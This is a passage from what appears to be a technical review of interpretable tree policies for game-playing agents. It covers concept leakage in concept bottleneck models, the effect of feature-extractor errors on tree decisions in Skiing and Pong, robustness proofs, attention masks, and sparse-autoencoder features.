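| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

Hard concepts did 1.4 points worse than the best soft model in the table on the hospital task and 3.2 points worse on the birds. The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 named the right species in 82.1 per cent of photographs but got all the attributes right in only about one in a thousand. Koh and colleagues used the same λ for their bird model and reported an average concept error of 3.1 per cent. If the two models are similar, the average concept error can be low even when almost every description contains a mistake.

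Hard concepts reduce accuracy partly because g predicts each concept separately and may combine "fur" with "scales". The autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions as additional inputs. It recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, but each pass through the hospital training set took 173 seconds instead of 27.

Havasi and colleagues also corrected the concepts by hand. The hard models improved, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse, because each correction erased the extra information that f had been using. Koh and colleagues had seen such models improve on most of their tests, though by less. One difference is that for the birds, Koh and colleagues replaced a concept with an extreme value from the training data, whereas Havasi and colleagues set its probability to 0 or 1.

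All these experiments used neural networks or linear models for f. A tree fitted by CART cannot be trained jointly with g, because no gradient passes through its yes-or-no tests. A tree fitted after g therefore avoids the strongest form of leakage, unless g comes from a jointly trained neural policy that is then distilled into the tree. In that case, the reward has already shaped the concept values the tree uses.

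The other difference is that an axis-parallel tree tests one value at a time. Havasi and colleagues describe a classifier that gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, so f can tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities, even though both animals have fur and a tail. An axis-parallel tree needs a staircase of splits to make this comparison, but a tree with INTERPRETER's difference features needs only one node. The features that make a small Pong tree possible therefore also make this kind of leak easier to use.

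### Recent remedies and a defence of leakage

Newer work tries to measure leakage directly instead of inferring it from suspiciously good answers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory, and describes an earlier measure by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that estimates how much a concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. In the Pong example, such a measure could detect a "ball is above paddle" value that reveals the ball's speed, if speed is also on the list. It would miss leakage about the opponent's position if the designer had left that concept out.

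*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires only that the concept be predictable from its unit, so the unit can also carry extra information. The paper's "minimal" models add a prediction of the unit's value from the concept. If the unit is 0.62 for one input and 0.92 for another, and the true answer is "yes" for both, "yes" isn't enough to predict which value the unit has. Training to reduce this prediction error therefore pushes the two values together, with a result similar to rounding them during training.

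*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the strict view that designers must eliminate leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues had already offered an argument for tolerating it. They treat a gap between soft and hard accuracy as a useful sign that the concept list probably lacks something the task needs, which an expert can then look for. Leaked information helps a classifier that only has to be accurate, but people usually choose a decision-tree policy so that they can read it or prove things about it, and leakage undermines both.

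Leakage is easy to diagnose with trees by fitting one tree to the soft concepts and another to the rounded ones, then comparing their returns and the tests at their nodes. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), cited in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), proposed using trees to inspect and control leakage.

### Learning concepts while the agent plays

Labelling takes more work in reinforcement learning, because an agent sees millions of screens and the screens change as it improves. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) spreads a small number of labels over two to five rounds of training. In each round, it keeps a random sample of the screens the current agent sees while playing, to avoid near-copies. Five networks then predict the concepts, and *LICORICE* requests labels for the screens where they disagree most. It trains g on all the labels so far, freezes it, and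 trains f on the game's reward with PPO.

The table gives the results with correct labels. The labels came from the games' source code or, for the Atari games, from memory-based extraction, not from people. The return is a percentage of what an agent with the true concepts achieved.

| Environment | Concepts | Labels | Return | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole, pole balancing from images | 4 | 500 | 100 | 0.02 (mean squared error) |
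| DoorKey, a grid with a key and a door | 12 | 300 | 99 | 5 per cent |
| DynamicObstacles, a grid with moving balls | 11 | 300 | 99 | 0 per cent |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 100 | 5 per cent |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 100 | 24 per cent |

A jointly trained agent with unlimited labels used between 1 and 15 million of them to reach about the same return. How the labels are used matters most in PixelCartPole, where the best of three simpler methods reached only 36 per cent with the same 500 labels.

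In Pong, return is a poor measure of concept accuracy. With 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99 per cent of the best return while getting 65 per cent of its concept values wrong. That error rate overstates the problem, because a Pong value counts as wrong unless it matches the correct category exactly, out of 88 to 704, whereas Boxing allows an error of 5 pixels. Many of the mistakes may be off by only one category. Some concepts, such as the paddle's jerk, may also hardly matter for play. But f learned from g's predictions and could adapt to their errors, as a policy can adapt to a detector that always places the ball too high.

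The Pong concepts derive from VIPER's state. They include the ball's height relative to the paddle but omit the paddle's own height, which leaves seven numbers. If VIPER's code does the same, that explains why Bastani and colleagues listed eight quantities but counted seven dimensions. Their tree would then have had the most useful relational concept, and its 769 nodes would have some cause other than a staircase.

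Ye and colleagues pass only the most likely category of each discrete concept to f, which blocks leaks through probabilities. But a concept with 176 categories can still carry more than seven bits, so this is a much weaker restriction than limiting each concept to yes or no. The main protection is that g learns from labels alone. They checked the concepts' accuracy. In four environments, they also corrupted a fifth of the discrete values at random, or added noise to the continuous ones, then restored the true values one concept at a time. Return rose as they restored the values, which shows that f responds sensibly to true concepts. They did not report a separate test for leakage.

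When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the agents reached 83 per cent of the best return in DoorKey and 88 per cent in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments. In Boxing, 98 per cent of the resulting concept values were wrong.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested for leakage in a cooking game for several agents whose concepts and policy were trained jointly. Without leakage, replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values should improve performance, or at least not reduce it. Performance fell very slightly, which the paper takes as a sign of some leakage. Sequentially trained agents earned about as much reward as jointly trained ones.

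### An unnamed channel beside the concepts

If the concept list is incomplete, designers can add an explicit channel for the missing information. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural policy for a game of tag between two teams of robots. Its concepts include whether an opponent is close enough to tag, which opponent to pursue and which strategy the other team is following. Some versions also have a residual layer, a set of unnamed numbers that f receives along with the concepts. These versions predicted only three of the five kinds of concept and left the other two to the residual layer.

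In this design, the unnamed numbers can repeat what the concepts express, so f could ignore the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues counter this with whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between all the numbers. But uncorrelated numbers can still share information. Suppose a concept is −1, 0 or 1 when the ball is below, level with or above the paddle, each equally often, and an unnamed number is 1 when the ball is level and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is zero, yet f can still use the unnamed number to determine whether the ball is level. In practice, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict concepts from the wrong units after whitening.

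Adding an extra channel also doesn't stop the named units from leaking. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but g had concept labels for only two of the signs. Knowing those two signs gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, because they settle the answer when they agree and leave even odds when they differ. The joint model exceeded 90 per cent by leaking the third sign through the two named units. When they added a free unit for the missing concept, it did not reliably represent that concept, and the named units kept leaking.

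Havasi and colleagues had better results when they used a side channel of yes-or-no units alongside hard concepts. Correcting the named concepts still worked, and when a user needed an answer explained by the concepts alone, they could average over the channel's possible values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues, however, that a side channel sacrifices interpretability.

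In a tree, the channel is at least visible. A reader can't interpret a node that tests "unnamed number 3 is at most 0.41", but can see that it is uninterpretable and count how many decisions pass through such nodes. Leakage inside a named concept can't be seen this way. Zabounidis and colleagues expect interpretability to fall as the channel grows, and they leave a full analysis to later work. As evidence that the concepts keep their meaning, they report g's accuracy and the effect of correcting its mistakes. Their robots receive positions and velocities rather than images, so extracting concepts is easier than in Atari.

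### Coordinates that the reward can adjust

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) deliberately also trains the extractor on the reward. Its system, INSIGHT, first trains a small extractor network to output object coordinates by imitating large vision models. It then uses the reward to refine these coordinates while a symbolic policy learns to use them. The policy is an EQL network, which expresses its decisions as equations. On nine Atari games and a driving task, INSIGHT outperformed all the other neuro-symbolic methods in the comparison. The paper attributes the gain to more accurate coordinates for the objects that matter to the policy.

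Joint training had the opposite effect on the x-ray concepts. A likely reason is that accurate coordinates often help the policy earn reward, since a paddle has to meet the ball. This doesn't apply to objects the policy ignores. Better accuracy also doesn't rule out leakage, because a ball position that is off by half a pixel whenever the opponent is high would still count as accurate, even though the error encodes where the opponent is. Replacing the learned coordinates with OCAtari's and measuring the return again, as in the cooking game, would show whether the policy depends on such offsets.

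INSIGHT has a language model explain the policy in words, and the paper leaves quantitative evaluation of these explanations to future work. The explanations rely on the coordinates' names, so they would repeat any mismatch between a name and its number. The paper notes that the EQL network cannot express the logical operations some tasks require. A decision tree can express them, but a CART tree would stop the reward's gradients from reaching the perception network. A tree like iTRACE's, which passes gradients through its tests, could replace the EQL network. The reward could then still shift the concepts, as it can with the EQL network.

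## How far trust in the tree depends on the feature extractor

An agent that plays from the screen computes its action as T(g(x)), where x is the screen, g is the feature extractor and T is the tree. Reading T shows what the agent does with the numbers it receives, but trust in the whole agent also depends on g. The numbers must be close to the true values, or the tree can take a branch meant for a different situation. Each number's name must describe what it measures, or a reader can misunderstand what the tree does. A proof about T applies to the game only if the numbers g produces match what is on the screen.

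Any one of these can fail on its own. A detector with a constant offset misleads people reading the tree but doesn't necessarily hurt play. A detector that sometimes fails to find the ball produces correctly named numbers that are occasionally useless.

### A Skiing rule with imperfect positions

In one Skiing state, the SCoBots tree steers right because the skier's signed distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Delfosse and colleagues comment that the agent "selects the correct action for the right reasons". The distance came from the game's memory, so it was almost exact. For their neural agents, they simulated detector errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis and 5 per cent of objects missing. Those figures can be used to work out how the same rule would perform with less accurate positions.

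The distance is the difference between two positions, so its error has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels, as does the error in a speed computed from two noisy positions. At a true distance of 18 pixels, the measured distance falls below 15 whenever the error is below −3, which happens in about 24 per cent of frames.

Missing objects add to this. The rule needs both the skier and the flag, and the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If the program then sets the distance to 0, as Grandien and colleagues' does, the test fails however far away the flag is. The table shows how often the test gives the wrong answer.

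| True distance in pixels | Wrong through noise alone | Wrong through noise or a missing object |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 18 | 24 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 22 | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 30 | under 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |

Noise in an object's position can change the tree's decision only near a split threshold, but a missing object, recorded as 0, can change it even when the true position is far from the threshold. If the object disappears for a single frame, using its last known position instead of 0 would nearly eliminate this error. A skier who turns the wrong way for one frame can also correct the mistake in the next. Errors do serious harm when they last until the skier has passed the gate, and the simulation hardly ever produces errors that long.

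### When an error cannot change the action

The example suggests a general condition. Suppose the extractor's error in feature i is never larger than e_i. The true state follows one path through the tree, and each test on that path compares a feature f_i with a threshold v. If the true value of f_i is more than e_i away from v in all of these tests, the measured values give the same answers and lead to the same leaf and action. The condition doesn't have to hold for tests elsewhere in the tree.

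If each position in the Skiing example is off by at most 3 pixels, the distance is off by at most 6, so the test is safe when the true distance is below 9 or above 21. For an oblique split on w1·f1 + w2·f2 + …, the error is at most |w1|·e_1 + |w2|·e_2 + …. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an error may lead to a different leaf with the same action.

The condition also works in reverse, so the program can check it during play using only the measured values. If each value is more than e_i from its threshold, the true state must follow the same path. A measured distance of 18 fails this check, since the true distance could be anywhere from 12 to 24. The program could flag such decisions or switch to a cautious default. The check takes one subtraction per test.

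When errors have no upper limit, as with the simulated noise, the probability that the tree leaves the correct path is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the tests on that path. On a path of six distance tests, with every distance 10 pixels from its threshold, each test fails about 0.9 per cent of the time, so the tree leaves the path in at most 5.5 per cent of frames.

Features computed from several frames are much more sensitive to extractor errors. In VIPER's Pong state, if the extractor gets the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk by subtracting successive positions, an error of up to e in each position becomes up to 2e, 4e and 8e. Bastani and colleagues measure robustness with a single ε for all features, which was between 0.5 and 2.8 at the five states they checked. If they measured distance in pixels and time in frames, the guarantee would require positions accurate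 to between a sixteenth and about a third of a pixel, depending on the state. A detector accurate to the nearest pixel can be off by half a pixel, so the guarantee would not cover it at any of the five. The tree might still play well with that detector, since the jerk may rarely affect its decisions.

### Accurate numbers with the wrong names

A feature's value can be exact even when its name is misleading. Grandien and colleagues' program fills its slots in order of distance from the player, so "flag 1" in Skiing would be whichever pole is nearer. When the skier crosses the middle of the gate, the slot switches to the other pole and the distance jumps by the width of the gate. Every distance is correct, but someone who takes "flag 1" to mean the left pole will misread the tree's rule on one side of the gate.

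The return doesn't reveal such mistakes, because a policy trained on these numbers adapts to whatever they measure. Concept leakage is a subtler form of the same problem.

Some extractors avoid wrong names by leaving their features unnamed. *ReShap* (2026), like SILVER, builds readable policies on 16 such features from a convolutional network. That is few enough for a small tree, but a reader can't check feature 7 against the screen, because nobody has claimed that it measures anything in particular.

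### What a proof over features leaves out

VIPER's robustness result guarantees the same action for all feature values within ε of a given state. A small change to the picture may still change the action, because the extractor could turn it into a large change in the features.

The filter that weights each pixel by its height is an extreme example. On a dark screen of 84 by 84 pixels where the ball is a single pixel of brightness 1, the weighted sum is exactly the ball's height. Nobody would notice if every pixel became brighter by 1/255, one step on the usual grey scale. But the weights in each column add up to 3,570, and there are 84 columns, so the sum would rise by 84 × 3,570 / 255, or 1,176. Every proof about the tree would still be true, but the tree would receive a ball height more than fourteen times the height of the screen.

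This extractor is easy to repair. If it first treats each pixel as lit only when its brightness exceeds 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can affect the result. A designer can therefore sometimes prove in one line that an extractor is robust. This kind of proof isn't available for trained convolutional networks, because their outputs depend on thousands of weighted sums that nobody designed for this purpose.

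A proof about the whole policy would need two parts. The first is a proof that the extractor's value for each feature i is within e_i of the true value, for every game state in question and every screen that can show it. The second is a proof that the tree behaves correctly whenever the errors stay within those bounds.

The toy Pong proof could provide the second part with a modest change. Its formula currently uses the true state s for both the tree's input and the game's movement rules. The tree would instead receive s + η, where η is an error between −e and e in each coordinate, while the ball and paddle would still move according to s. The formula would still consist of linear inequalities, with five more variables for each of the 40 steps. Z3 might take much longer, since the error could lead to several different leaves when s is near a threshold. But if Z3 found no counterexample, the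 tree would never lose with any extractor whose errors stay within those bounds.

The bound on the extractor's error is harder to obtain, but it may be feasible for Atari Pong. If the ball can be in 160 horizontal positions, and the ball and each paddle can be at 157 heights, there are about 620 million possible frames, ignoring the score. At the speed of iTRACE's Skiing network, an extractor could process them all in about 19 hours, not counting the time to draw them, and the largest error in each feature would be an exact bound. This method wouldn't work for images of a street, because the possible images can't all be listed.

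Another approach is to run a verifier on the extractor network itself. In 2018, Reluplex struggled with a network that had only seven inputs. Verifiers have improved since then, but a proof that a network's output hardly changes near a given image doesn't show that the output is right. A detector may mistake a tree in the image for the skier and make the same mistake on every nearby image.

### Whether the inputs must be interpretable too

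Researchers disagree about whether a readable tree on top of an unreadable extractor counts as an interpretable policy. Saulières's survey calls a policy inherently understandable if its form makes it interpretable, for example because it is a set of rules, and puts work on making the state readable in a separate category. Under this definition, the interpretable policies include the trees of Liu and colleagues, which test single pixels in Flappy Bird, and the soft trees of Coppens and colleagues.

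Delfosse and colleagues defend splitting the policy into steps that people can inspect one at a time. They concentrate on the decision step because others have already studied object detection thoroughly, and they point out that training each part separately simplifies the problem. Kohler and colleagues made a similar assumption when they took object positions from the game's memory.

The best argument for this view is that separating the extractor from the tree shows where a mistake came from. If a skier misses a gate, the log shows the distance the tree received. If that distance is 12 pixels but the recorded screen shows 18, the extractor was wrong. If both are 18 and the skier still turned away, the fault is in the tree. The Pong shortcut also supports this view, since it was a fault in the decision step that a better detector would not have removed.

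The opposing view is that a policy is interpretable only if its inputs are. Someone who explains that the skier turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away is making a claim about flags, and only the extractor connects the number with a flag. Suppose g is a large network that outputs one number called "should turn right", and T is a tree with a single test of whether this number exceeds 0.5. The tree is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why the skier turns right, because g computes the decision. So a readable tree isn't enough, and there must also be some requirement on what the extractor may compute.

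Delfosse and colleagues also accept that the inputs need meanings. They criticise concept learning without labels because nothing guarantees that the concepts match human ones, and they leave out the unnamed channel that Zabounidis and colleagues used. The two sides disagree about whether a name and a good record of accuracy are enough, or whether people must also be able to follow how the extractor computes each input's value.

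A feature extractor could earn trust through its accuracy, even if its users don't understand how it works. Pilots rely on altimeters in this way, because engineers have compared the instruments with known heights and know roughly how far off they can be. The comparison is weaker for concepts that have no known value to check against, such as which strategy an opposing team is following. It is also weaker because a neural network can fail completely on a screen that differs slightly from those in its tests, whereas an altimeter's errors usually grow in ways that engineers understand.

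The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on whether someone can bound the extractor's errors on the screens it will process in use. It also depends on what the reader wants to do with the tree. A readable tree is enough for fixing a bad rule, but justifying a particular decision to someone it has harmed also requires evidence that the extracted feature values were right in that case.

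### Checking the numbers against the truth

When a simulator or the game's memory supplies the true values, the most direct check is to run the tree on both the extracted and the true features for each frame and count how often the actions differ. This measures the effect of extraction errors on the policy better than a detection score, which treats an error far from any threshold the same as one that changes the action. Comparing the two runs also shows which test went wrong, so the designer knows which feature to improve first.

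The frames should come from games the finished agent played with its own extractor. If the two actions agree in all of n independent frames, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 frames, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Successive frames are nearly identical, not independent, so the sample has to come from many separate moments. Where no program can supply the true feature values, people have to label the frames, so finding rare errors takes a lot of work.

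Checking that a feature measures what its name says requires changing one thing on the screen and keeping the rest the same, which HackAtari makes possible by overwriting memory. If the opponent's paddle moves while the ball stays still, the ball's measured height should not change. A shift of half a pixel, which would hardly show in an average error, would be obvious in this test.

### Attention masks

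Some researchers build the extractor so that people can see which parts of the screen it uses. An attention mechanism multiplies the features at each screen location by a weight, and researchers can draw these weights over the image as a mask. Pham and Cangelosi (2025) found in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that the masks of ordinary convolutional networks often lie beside the objects instead of on them.

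The mask is displaced because convolutional networks usually examine the image through overlapping windows. With windows eight pixels wide that move four pixels at a time, an image 84 pixels wide gives 20 columns of features. Stretching the mask to the size of the image makes each column 4.2 pixels wide, although the windows start 4 pixels apart and cover 8. By Pham and Cangelosi's formula, this one layer displaces the mask by up to 3.8 pixels, or about seven pixels on a full-size Atari screen. The displacement is zero when the windows don't overlap.

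The extractor has two stages. The first computes the mask using windows that don't overlap, and the second uses ordinary overlapping layers to help the agent learn. On 57 Atari games, this design did about as well as an ordinary network with attention. Its average score relative to human players was 944 per cent by one measure, against 955 for the ordinary network, and 157 per cent by another, against 146. Both averages were lower with the first stage alone.

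Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate masks in all 57 games, regardless of how well the agent scored. They judged the masks by eye, noting that there is no standard benchmark for interpretability. When they ran a model trained on one game in another, the mask still highlighted objects, which they take as a sign that it is reliable on unfamiliar input. The result could equally mean that the mask picks out anything that looks like an object, whether or not the decision depends on it. The second stage can also combine the weighted features in any way, so the mask shows where the information came from but not what the network computed from it.

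*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses part of this problem. Its attention network is separate from the network that predicts the action, and the mask is applied before the prediction. Training also pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1. A location with a value of exactly 0 contributes nothing to the prediction, whereas one with a low weight still can. But even a perfect mask doesn't supply the numbers a tree needs, and it leaves the same ambiguity as the importance maps did in Pong.

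### Features inside game-playing networks

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. They used a statistical method to combine the many channels of the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a few features. They then computed how much each feature, at each place on the screen, raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success.

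This revealed mistakes similar to those of a detector that reports objects that aren't there. At one point, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Neither error changed the agent's behaviour. In a third case, an enemy hid a real buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent, which has no memory, landed on it.

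Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to remove the feature they had identified as detecting buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and other failures hardly changed, which is good evidence that the feature did detect buzzsaws. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A tree that received only the named feature would lack these and could fail where the network succeeds.

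Not every feature had a clear name. The 16 hand-written labels for one layer include "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "Velocity info or left edge of screen". The agent has to avoid buzzsaws and land on platforms, so a tree that tested the first feature would give a reader little idea of whether it was reacting to a danger or to a safe place.

How interpretable the features were depended heavily on the number of levels used in training. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features were interpretable. The table averages their results over two networks for each number of levels.

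| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 1,000 | 74 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 10,000 | 97 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 100,000 | 99 per cent | 84 per cent |

"Understanding RL Vision" proposes that interpretable features tend to arise only when the training situations are varied enough, since a network that can memorise its levels can do well without learning general features. The paper calls this hypothesis "highly unproven", and its judgements of which features were interpretable were subjective. If the hypothesis is right, trees built on the hidden features of Atari agents may be hard to interpret, because most Atari games look nearly the same each time.

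A network can play well even if its feature extractor is never trained. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave agents a convolutional network with fixed random weights and trained only the layers after it. In Pong with random action repeats, three such agents used just 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer, and the two with more active units scored above 18. Removing the active units reduced play to a random level in four games.

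Seven numbers would be a convenient input for a tree, but each comes from a unit that adds up 3,136 outputs of the random network, so none has an obvious name. The experiment shows which numbers the agent needs, but not what they mean. It also shows that a high score is not evidence that the extractor has learned to recognise a ball.

Single units are often hard to name because networks can store more facts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a coin raises unit 1 by 1, a buzzsaw raises unit 2 by 1, and an enemy raises both by 0.7. A tree that tests whether unit 1 is above 0.5 then sends coins and enemies down the same branch. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robot policies that take camera images and instructions in words. No single number inside those networks stands for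 a fact such as the gripper holding a black bowl.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such facts. Its encoder turns the network's activations h into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds h from z. Training penalises rebuilding error and activity in z, so only a few numbers are active at a time. In the example, it could learn one number each for coin, buzzsaw and enemy. The method relies on the facts rarely occurring together. A coin and a buzzsaw on the same screen give (1, 1), which looks like an unusually strong enemy.

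Results for agents trained by reinforcement learning are still modest. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a DQN trained on a simple task and found some features that people could interpret, but also many that never became active. A tree could ignore the inactive ones, just as INTERPRETER masks idle features, but DuPlessie concludes that the method needs more work before it suits reinforcement learning.

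Someone still has to name the remaining features and test whether the names fit. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of an agent that plays a rule-based game with human-defined concepts, such as the shape or the bucket the agent selects. It measures precision, the share of a feature's activations in which the concept is present, and coverage, the share of decisions involving the concept in which a matching feature is active. A tree needs both. If it relies on a "buzzsaw" feature with high precision but low coverage, it will rarely mistake something else for a buzzsaw, but it will miss most buzzsaws.

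The same work also trains its autoencoder to predict the agent's action from z, so that the features keep information relevant to behaviour. This could make a tree's explanations circular. If a feature mainly encodes the network's upcoming choice, the tree can imitate the network almost perfectly with a single test on that feature, but the test doesn't show why the network made the choice.
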